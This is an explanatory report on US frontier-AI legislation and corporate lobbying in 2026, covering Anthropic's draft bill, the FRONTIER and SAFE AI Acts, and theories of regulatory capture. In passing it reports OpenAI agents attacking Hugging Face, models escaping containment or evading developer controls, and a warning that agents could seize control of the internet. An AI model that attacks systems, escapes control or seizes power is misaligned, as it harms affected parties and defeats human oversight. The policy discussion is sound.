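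Seven weeks later the two sponsors took out the part on frontier models and introduced it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Four members from both parties joined them, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill would have required independent evaluators that met federal standards to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. It would also have given the Commerce Department broad powers to write detailed rules and let the commerce secretary suspend dangerous work. In return, it would have limited how far state rules could go.

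Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill because he thought fixed rules could not keep up with the technology. In a statement that Capitol Releases reprinted, he called for a competitive market of verifiers instead.

Whether this was a good trade depends on what the states would otherwise have done. None of the three state laws lets officials stop a dangerous model, and the Illinois audits start only in 2028, so in July FRONTIER offered more protection than it took away. But its preemption clause would have ruled out stricter state laws, probably including the evaluations every 120 days that the Massachusetts Senate voted for that month. Saxena reported in mid-September that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer and that none had reached the floor.

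### Calls for rules, and a voluntary accord

In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office says the statement led directly to a bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. The bill would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, track how much AI systems contribute to developing their successors.

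Amodei (2026) went further in September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, having democratic governments and industry manage the pace of development together, and seeking a safety agreement with China while keeping chip export controls. OpenAI also called for mandatory federal rules that month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, pressed for government safeguards. Both companies had an interest in rules that would hold their rivals to the same pace, though such rules would also restrict their own work.

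Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as coming from "negative forces". On 29 September he and the heads of six companies instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that he had ordered federal agencies to use for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. (AP names Altman instead of Brockman.)

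The accord asks each company for four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems. The outside check is closer to a compliance audit than to an independent risk evaluation, because it covers only the company's controls.

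Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) points out that it has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Trump was not serious about the risks.

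Company heads could sign the accord and still want a law, since its text allows that legislators might later make the four steps binding. But signing committed them to much less than Amodei and OpenAI were asking for. The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthropic said the draft reflected its Advanced AI Framework, a set of policy proposals from earlier in the year. The draft would have required developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

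The procedure for stopping a model drew the most criticism. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes how it would work:

1. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, provided that the payment did not depend on the result.
2. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department.
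3. The department could act only on a foreseeable and imminent risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls.
4. The department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other federal agency or official could suspend one.

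California's SB 53 uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define the disasters that a developer must plan for, whereas Anthropic's draft used them to limit when the government could step in. Officials therefore could not have used this power against a model that was about to injure 40 people.

In thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had supported SB 1047, gave the example of the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, which caused far less than $1 billion of damage and so would not have met the threshold for suspension. The draft did, however, require developers to report a model that broke out of containment and gained access to outside systems.

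#### The court order

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make it harder to block a dangerous model than it already was. The department would have to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to either. The judge would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

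Calvin's objection is partly right. A judge could order a suspension only after finding an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, so the danger would already be part of the case. But the judge could still refuse the order because of its cost to the company, and the draft gave no instruction to weigh that cost against the risk.

Anthropic had practical reasons to want a judge involved. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock thought the draft's emergency and rule-making powers were much weaker than FRONTIER's, but conceded that someone who took safety seriously might still limit them out of distrust of the executive branch. A hostile president could easily abuse them against one company. Mowshowitz was less forgiving, concluding that Anthropic was more afraid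 of the rules being used against it than of the government being unable to enforce them against everyone (thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*). Requiring a court order would protect every developer from political abuse, so the clause served the public as well as Anthropic, but this does not explain why the draft set so many other conditions.

#### The preemption clause

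The draft would have overridden state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which are central to the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could have kept their laws on child protection and whistleblowers, and people could still have sued developers under ordinary state liability law.

Another clause was meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In October, eight states were suing OpenAI and had asked a court to forbid further testing of its advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. If enacted, the clause could have denied them that remedy.

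Anthropic had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate." That position allows a strong federal law to preempt state laws, so Anthropic's draft was consistent with it only if the draft was strong. Hashim and Bullock both compared the draft with FRONTIER, and that comparison suggests the draft was not strong enough.

| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
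|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need to meet federal standards | Register and certify themselves |
| Evaluators' position | Weaker terms of access | Continuing appointment and better access to information |
| Department's power to write detailed rules | Very strong | Almost none |
| Stopping a model | Commerce secretary can suspend work | A judge decides, at the department's request |
| State duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Preempted | Preempted |
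| State power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | No specific bar | Barred |

Bullock expected that evaluators, with no standards to meet, would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Worse, the Commerce Department would have had no rule-making power to tighten the requirements later, and the states would have lost their power to do so. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, said that anyone who preempted state safety laws should at least create a federal system that could change with time.

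The draft improved on FRONTIER in places. Hashim praised its provisions on company security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research. Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic credit for proposing a bill at all, which he said was more than other frontier developers had done. Other companies therefore faced less criticism partly because they had proposed less legislation. But Bullock also thought political support for safety had grown so much since July that any new bill should go further than FRONTIER.

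#### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics within days. He said the draft put proposals the company had advocated for months into legislative language, but did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law. He wrote that Anthropic had maintained since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a "very strong" federal standard, and that any preemption should be narrow. But some members of Congress would not vote for a law that left both the states and the federal government free to regulate.

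He conceded most on preemption. Anthropic would make clear that states could set standards for evaluators, and would let them regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. He also agreed that the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds probably needed another look, and said the company was working on ways to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator.

Cimino defended the court order by comparing it to how the government handles urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants. Mowshowitz replied that the comparison supported the opposite conclusion. Under federal workplace safety law, officials can obtain a temporary court order before the employer has received notice, so the employer must stop before it can contest the order. Copying that procedure would let Anthropic answer much of the complaint about delay, but the company would still have to decide how much proof the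 judge should require. Cimino said only that the bar should not be so high that the power could not be used when needed.

Cimino also wrote that the new power would not replace the government's existing national security powers. The reported text seems to conflict with this, since it barred every other federal agency and official from suspending a model.

### The essays of 30 November

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 30 November, five weeks before the new majorities were due to take office, Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI each published an essay on how to control advanced AI.

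Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises its five elements:

- Developers would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
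- Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
- Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If each model helps build the next within weeks, people have little time to find out what the newest one can do. A delay of two or three months per generation would give them more time, but it would not address models that are dangerous from the start, which is what the testing is for.

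Amodei also changed his company's emphasis on the states. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him as writing that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's draft would have stopped states from going further on audits, disclosure and incident reports. His wording still leaves room for some preemption. He added that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits, which fits Anthropic's opposition to the liability shield in Illinois.

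Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about liability and the states, but he doubted that the law could make risk reports honest, because a company could write one document to satisfy the law and rely on another in practice. He cited Anthropic, which had written a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its existing safety policy. Two of Amodei's critics in Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. Amodei considers even a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might develop superintelligence first.

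OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, is more general. It proposes a starting point for shared safety standards and argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also defends competition between developers as a way to drive progress and prevent a concentration of power. The essay mentions neither Congress nor state law, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI would still want federal rules to displace state ones. The omission is notable because OpenAI had asked for preemption in 2025 and had since come to support several state laws.

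### Three bills that leave state laws standing

Congress now has three serious proposals on frontier AI, according to Hashim and colleagues. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a "remarkable shift". The change is clearest in Trahan's FRONTIER Act, because her July version would have preempted those laws.

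| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Republican Celeste Maloy | Democrat Adam Schiff | Democrat Lori Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside each company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before each release | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |

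The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require human oversight of AI research, which together could amount to a ban on fully automated research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. That is a long time if Amodei was right to warn in September that a group of AI agents might be able to take control of the entire internet within six to 12 months.

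In discussing an earlier plan for private assessors, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that with only about five frontier developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It also warned that compulsory testing would have little force unless CAISI had enough staff to keep up with every release. The SAFE AI Act would give CAISI even more work, because its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release.

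Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs, one of the sponsors, calling the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", the same phrase Amodei used about the states 11 days later. Maloy said the bill would leave room for her state, Utah, to set safeguards. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not joined the revised version, although Trahan says they are still talking. He may still want some preemption, but his absence alone does not show that.

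#### Where the companies stand

The developers' earlier statements give some idea of what they would accept in these bills.

Anthropic's position is closest to the SAFE AI Act. Like the bill, Amodei's essay supports embedded evaluators and limits on pace. They may differ on who can stop a model, since Anthropic's October draft gave that decision to a judge and the bill would give it to the commerce secretary. They may also differ on liability. Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, whereas a rule covering any unintended action by a model could make even a careful developer liable.

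In October, OpenAI proposed to California that independent technical assessments take place when serious risks arise. That proposal is compatible in principle with all three bills. The MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval for every release, even if no one had identified a serious risk.

Google objected to the Massachusetts evaluations because there were no agreed standards for testing models. The SAFE AI Act would address that objection by having the government set safety standards, though Google could still dislike the standards themselves. The leaders of Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the September accord, which commits their companies only to voluntary controls and outside auditors. Signing it did not mean supporting or opposing any of the three bills.

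#### What Congress could pass

AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had still not agreed whether a federal law should preempt state rules. Before the election, some Democrats feared that Republicans would use their last weeks in control to force through their own bill, perhaps the original FRONTIER Act (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). That now looks unlikely. The podcast host Rob Wiblin has heard in Washington that preemption is "basically off the table" until the new Congress meets (Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*).

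Trump prefers self-regulation and can veto a strict federal law. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Maloy is the only Republican who has sponsored or cosponsored any of the three bills.

The states do not have to wait for federal law. Newsom's administration has recommended that California be able to order a model's shutdown in an emergency, put major developers under continuing independent evaluation, and cap the computing power they devote to automated AI research. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through. The legislature returns on 7 December.

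## Why do companies facing the same rules take different sides?

Much of the disagreement among AI developers arises because the same rule costs some companies more than others. Developers tend to support laws that require what they already do, and they become more willing to accept a law once they expect it to pass. Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation because it would hold back smaller competitors, but the exemptions in the laws both companies have supported are mostly evidence against this. It is harder to tell whether executives believe what they say about the dangers of AI, because their beliefs and commercial interests have usually led to the same positions.

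### Five explanations

Each explanation predicts something different, and each has at least one case that fits it badly.

| Explanation | Prediction | A case that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost | Companies support rules that require what they already do | OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047 after promising to do much of what it required |
| Advantage over competitors | Companies support rules that cost their rivals more, and resist exemptions for those rivals | Anthropic supported an exemption for smaller companies in SB 53 |
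| Reputation | Companies take the side of the staff, customers or officials they most need | Anthropic lobbied against the 2025 moratorium and angered the White House |
| Belief about risk | Companies keep the same position when it becomes costly | Anthropic's draft federal bill gave the government weaker powers than a bill already before Congress |
| Business model | Companies that publish model weights, or own shares in many start-ups, oppose rules that burden those activities | Andreessen Horowitz criticised SB 53, which spares most start-ups |

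The business model explanation fits Meta best, because its published models would have stayed under SB 1047's duty of care even after strangers modified them. A company that runs its models on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, so the same duty would have been easier for it to meet. Meta accepted SB 53, which contained no such duty.

An audit costs a small company a larger share of its income than it costs a big one. If a law required an audit of every AI developer in which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has holdings, the firm would in effect pay for each audit.

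### How a united industry splits

Political scientists have studied the same puzzle in industries with a longer record of regulation. Drahos (2025), in *Breaking ranks*, examined why American oil and gas companies split over a federal rule on methane, a greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipelines. The resulting theory separates what a company wants from what it says in public:

1. The company compares what the rule would cost with what it might gain, including any improvement in its industry's reputation. This gives its genuine preference.
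2. It considers outside pressure. Campaigners and investors may push it to support the rule. Other companies in the industry usually push the other way, and one that breaks ranks can lose influence in its trade association.
3. It judges whether the rule will pass anyway. If so, even a company that dislikes the rule may support it in order to influence the details.
4. These decisions add up. An industry stays united against a rule that is expensive and that it thinks it can stop. It splits when companies that can comply cheaply come under strong public pressure, which Drahos calls "coalition splintering". It may reunite in support once the opponents decide that they can't win.

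The methane rule was a good test because three successive presidents adopted, repealed and restored much the same policy. Under President Obama, more than 30 companies publicly opposed the rule or asked for a looser one. A few favoured it but kept quiet. "We had our opinion, but we also wanted to be a team player too," one executive recalled. When the first Trump administration moved to repeal the rule, 12 companies publicly supported federal regulation, starting with ExxonMobil. By then leaks had become cheaper to find and fix, investors were pressing for action, and some companies wanted one national rule instead of many state ones. Under President Biden, the main trade association supported federal regulation too.

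Drahos based this account on 71 confidential interviews, 28 of them with people from companies and trade associations, and on internal industry documents that a congressional inquiry released.

The theory fits the AI bills of 2024 and 2025 fairly well. Anthropic had already written a safety policy, so it could comply cheaply, and one of its co-founders had signed the employees' statement for SB 1047. The other large developers stopped resisting openly when SB 53 looked likely to pass. Drahos also found that companies feared any support for a mild rule would lead to a stricter one. An oil executive called the first methane rule "the camel's nose under the tent". The same fear could explain why Andreessen Horowitz objected to a law that exempts most start-ups. The fear had some basis, since Illinois added compliance audits to the Californian model within a year.

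The theory is less useful for explaining the disagreement in 2026. Oil companies mostly argued over whether to have a federal methane rule at all, and Drahos could not establish how strict a rule the supporters would have accepted. OpenAI and Anthropic now both accept regulation, but they disagree about how often outsiders should test a model and who may stop it.

### When a costly rule pays

*The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard, 2020) explains business support for regulation through competition alone. A rule that raises every company's costs may raise one company's costs less than its rival's. The rival then produces less, the price rises, and the company with the lower compliance costs sells more at the higher price. If it gains more from this than it spends on complying, it has a reason to lobby for the rule.

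An invented example shows how large the difference has to be. Two companies, A and B, sell the same AI service. The price in dollars is 120 minus the total number of units they sell. Each chooses how much to sell, given what the other sells. Without a safety law, they have no costs, and each sells 40 units at $40 and makes $1,600. A new law costs B $12 per unit. The table shows how A does at different levels of its own compliance costs.

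| A's compliance cost per unit | Price | Units A sells | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | $40 | 40 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| $3 | $45 | 42 | $1,764 | $1,089 |
| $6 | $46 | 40 | $1,600 | $1,156 |
| $9 | $47 | 38 | $1,444 | $1,225 |

If compliance costs A $3 per unit, A makes $164 more than it did without the law. At $6 its profit is unchanged, and at $9 it makes less than it did without the law, even though it still complies more cheaply than B. *The Enemy of My Enemy* gives the general formula in its mathematical appendix. A sells (120 − 2a + b) / 3 units, where a and b are the two companies' compliance costs per unit, and its profit is the square of that number. So A gains only if its compliance cost is less than half of B's.

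The more companies a law covers, the smaller the cost advantage a company needs to gain from it. When the law covers five companies, roughly the number subject to SB 53's heavier duties in 2025, one of them gains if its compliance cost is below 80 percent of its rivals' average. But competitors that the law does not cover always gain, because they can charge the higher price without any compliance cost. If three such competitors joined the five, the company's cost would have to be below half of its covered rivals' average. A company that wanted to use a safety law to hurt its rivals should therefore want as few exemptions as possible.

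Kennard tested the theory on a 2009 climate bill that would have made companies pay for carbon emissions. The aluminium producer Alcoa, which got most of its power from hydroelectric dams, supported the bill. Its competitor Noranda, which relied on coal power, threatened to move to Mexico. Across a larger sample, companies were significantly more likely to lobby for the bill if their competitors were in places where complying would be expensive. Their own expected costs made no significant difference. These results are based on companies' locations, so they are consistent with the theory but don't show what executives were thinking.

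Applying this model to AI has two problems. Nobody has published what each developer would pay to comply with a given bill, so it is impossible to say which developers have the necessary advantage. The model also assumes that compliance costs rise with each unit sold, but an audit costs about the same however many customers a developer has. A fixed cost would not make a competitor sell less unless it drove the competitor out of business, which is unlikely for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

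### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means shaping rules to benefit the regulated industry, or some firms in it, to the public's detriment. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the usual result of regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies this argument to technology. Large companies care more about a technical law than any voter does, and they know more about the subject than officials do. They can therefore present their own practices as the natural standard, which competitors with fewer resources may struggle to meet.

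Dickinson's main example is California's 2018 privacy law. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a ballot initiative, and industry lobbyists tried to shape it instead of blocking it. The law had vague definitions and burdened small firms more than large ones. But the lobbyists also softened it, so the example shows large companies escaping regulation as well as using it against others.

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

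Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked the attack, found it "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

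Anthropic gave its fullest answer a week after the accusation, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Amodei, its chief executive, pointed to SB 53's exemption for companies below its revenue threshold and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers.

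The point about customers is only a partial answer, because a start-up that builds its own model is a competitor. The exemption is a better answer. It does not lift every duty, but the law leaves out nearly all the companies that Sacks said he was defending. By Kennard's reasoning, a company seeking regulatory capture would have opposed the exemption.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker claimed he had heard that Amodei expected Anthropic to become the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this claim "complete and utter nonsense", according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier developers and help smaller ones. Sacks objected that any AI regulator would become a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license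 drivers. He said models would wait in line for approval while China raced ahead.

Kahn accepted that big companies usually comply with regulation more easily, but noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. This shows that regulation and competition can coexist, though opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

Sacks has a better case on open models. A small company may depend on a powerful model that a larger one has published. If a law led the larger company to withhold the weights, exempting small companies from that law would not restore their access. Amodei told critics that he wanted rules that allowed open models while addressing their particular risks, but whether both are possible depends on what the rules require.

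Critics of OpenAI's support for state rules in 2026 accused it of much the same thing. Dickinson cites a March 2025 letter in which OpenAI asked the US government to ban models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer it described as "state-controlled". OpenAI gave security reasons, but a ban on a named competitor would have helped it more directly than a reporting duty could. Altman had tried to prevent such suspicions in 2023, when he told senators that new laws should not stop smaller companies, open-source models or small-scale research.

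Those who accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups gain if fear of capture leads to weaker rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more persuasive because it opposes a central AI regulator yet gives little support to the accusation. It observes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors. The largest have more often turned existing regulations to their advantage.

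### What researchers have found

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) say capture occurs when industry influence produces a policy that harms the public interest. This definition also covers companies that weaken a law. They held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts, mostly American, included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None worked for a company that developed general-purpose models.

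Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them were doubtful. One thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. The other said developers were not yet seeking such barriers because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. That second reason no longer holds, since Anthropic was reportedly earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year by August 2026.

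The experts disagreed about why a company would support regulation. One thought some companies sincerely put public safety first. A former congressional staff member suspected that large companies wanted to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them nothing and force competitors to catch up. Most did not believe that the industry had already captured American AI policy, but experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions politicians discuss, as an important way for companies to gain influence.

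The interviews used a small sample and took place before the fight over SB 1047, so they cannot explain what any company did about a particular bill. But the main worry experts expressed in them was the opposite of Sacks's.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for agenda-setting in 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped the statements by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead to protect American values. Senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' caveats. Altman said that AI might one day help cure cancer but could not do so yet, and the subcommittee's chair later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

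Leach counts ten industry representatives but gives the total number of witnesses as both 21 and 16, so industry's share was between 48 and 63 percent. The categories also overlap, with Yoshua Bengio, who later campaigned for SB 1047, listed under both academia and the technology industry. The hearings show that senators and companies shared certain ideas, but senators could have gotten them elsewhere, and many people outside the industry also expect great benefits from AI.

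*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies and makes the strongest claim, calling the problem an emergency. It lists 27 ways companies gain influence over regulation and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications. The list is broad enough to include disputed readings of copyright law, and Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not measure how much capture occurs. Still, companies in the sample mostly seem to have wanted less regulation, which fits the fears of the experts in 2024 better than it fits the charge against Anthropic.

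### Testing the explanations on OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies have changed position several times, and the timing gives some evidence of why.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, SB 1047 | Opposed it | Asked for changes, then leaned in favour |
| 2025, state laws | Asked Washington to override them, then supported New York's | Opposed the moratorium and supported California's and New York's laws |
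| Spring 2026, Illinois | Backed a liability shield, then a bill with yearly audits | Opposed the shield and backed the bill with audits |
| Summer 2026, Massachusetts | Opposed evaluations every 120 days | Supported them |
| Autumn 2026 | Called for mandatory federal rules and for shutdown duties in California | Drafted a federal bill that would override parts of state laws, and asked California for court-ordered suspensions |

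OpenAI's record starts earlier, in May 2023, when Altman testified to the Senate and proposed a new federal agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a licence. At the same hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery instead asked senators to regulate particular uses of AI rather than "the technology itself".

The federal licence that Sam Altman proposed in 2023 would have been a heavier burden than anything in SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI opposed in 2024. Compliance cost therefore cannot explain both positions unless Altman did not expect Congress to act on his proposal. A consistent belief in federal regulation could explain both, but not OpenAI's request in March 2025 for relief from state rules, which offered only voluntary cooperation with the federal government in return.

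The third step in Drahos's theory, a judgement about what will pass, fits the dates better. OpenAI asked for relief soon after a president hostile to regulation took office, and turned to harmonising state rules a month after the Senate rejected the moratorium. It endorsed New York's law and California's 2026 bills only at a late stage. Illinois is a partial exception. OpenAI testified for SB 315 before either chamber had voted on that text, but lawmakers had modelled the bill on laws already passed elsewhere.

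OpenAI may also have become more worried. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused parts of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August, Kahn reported. It called for mandatory federal rules the next month. A pause delays a developer's work and costs it money, so it is better evidence of concern than endorsing rules is. But OpenAI also had to reassure customers and officials after the attack, which gave it good reason to pause whatever its leaders believed about the risk of catastrophe.

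Anthropic's position on developers' duties has changed less than its position on government power over them. Since 2024 it has wanted developers to publish honest safety plans, but both its first SB 1047 letter and its 2026 federal draft sought to limit officials' power to intervene.

Compliance cost explains Anthropic's support for disclosure, because the company already published such plans. Rivalry does not explain the draft well, because the draft would have overridden state duties for every large developer, which would have helped Anthropic's competitors too.

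Concern for reputation explains little about a company's position unless we know whose opinion the company values. If Anthropic had cared most about the White House's opinion, it would have kept quiet about the moratorium. The opinions of its staff and safety-minded customers may have mattered more. When safety advocates attacked the leaked draft, the company promised within days to revise the preemption clause. It may have done so to protect its reputation, or simply to correct a mistake.

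Sincere concern is the simplest explanation for why Anthropic opposed the moratorium even though doing so hurt it somewhat politically. It explains the company's position on the draft only if we also assume, plausibly, that Anthropic feared an administration that had already punished it would abuse stronger powers. But with enough such assumptions, almost any position fits a sincere belief, so sincerity is very hard to disprove.

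### Belief and interest

Drahos could compare companies' public statements with what insiders said in confidence. Some oil companies that publicly supported the methane rule also supported it in private, while others, according to an executive at another company, did not. The AI studies make no similar comparison. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, though they note that many companies were much less supportive of regulation in private than in public. Leach used public testimony, and Birhane and colleagues used news reports.

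Even private documents might not show whether a company's position comes from belief or interest, because interest can determine who leads the company. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that AI companies select leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI and expect enormous personal rewards from building it. A chief executive can sincerely hold that belief and still have the job partly because of it. The same applies to leaders who think that AI is very dangerous and that their company should therefore be among those building it.

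Amodei's proposed waiting period between models shows how hard it is to separate conviction from self-interest. It would slow Anthropic's own research, which suggests that he means what he says about the danger. But if Anthropic were ahead when the rule took effect, the delay would also help protect its lead.

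## What did rival AI election funds achieve in 2026?

AI executives and investors also took their disagreement into the 2026 elections, where two networks of campaign committees spent at least $60 million on races for Congress. One network wants a light federal law that overrides state rules, and the other wants stronger safeguards. Alex Bores, who helped write New York's RAISE Act, lost the race they spent the most on. Most of the candidates the networks backed won in November, but usually in seats they would have won anyway. The money may have decided one or two close primaries. So far there is little sign that it scared legislators away from regulating AI.

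### The two networks and their donors

Both networks work mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025). Its lead committee funds Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. In mid-October 2026, another committee, Building the Future, began running ads for candidates friendly to data centres.

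The network copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two share a strategist, Josh Vlasto. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker that the technology writer Molly White compiles from federal filings, lists the main donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. The Brockmans gave as individuals, so headlines about OpenAI fighting Anthropic are slightly imprecise.

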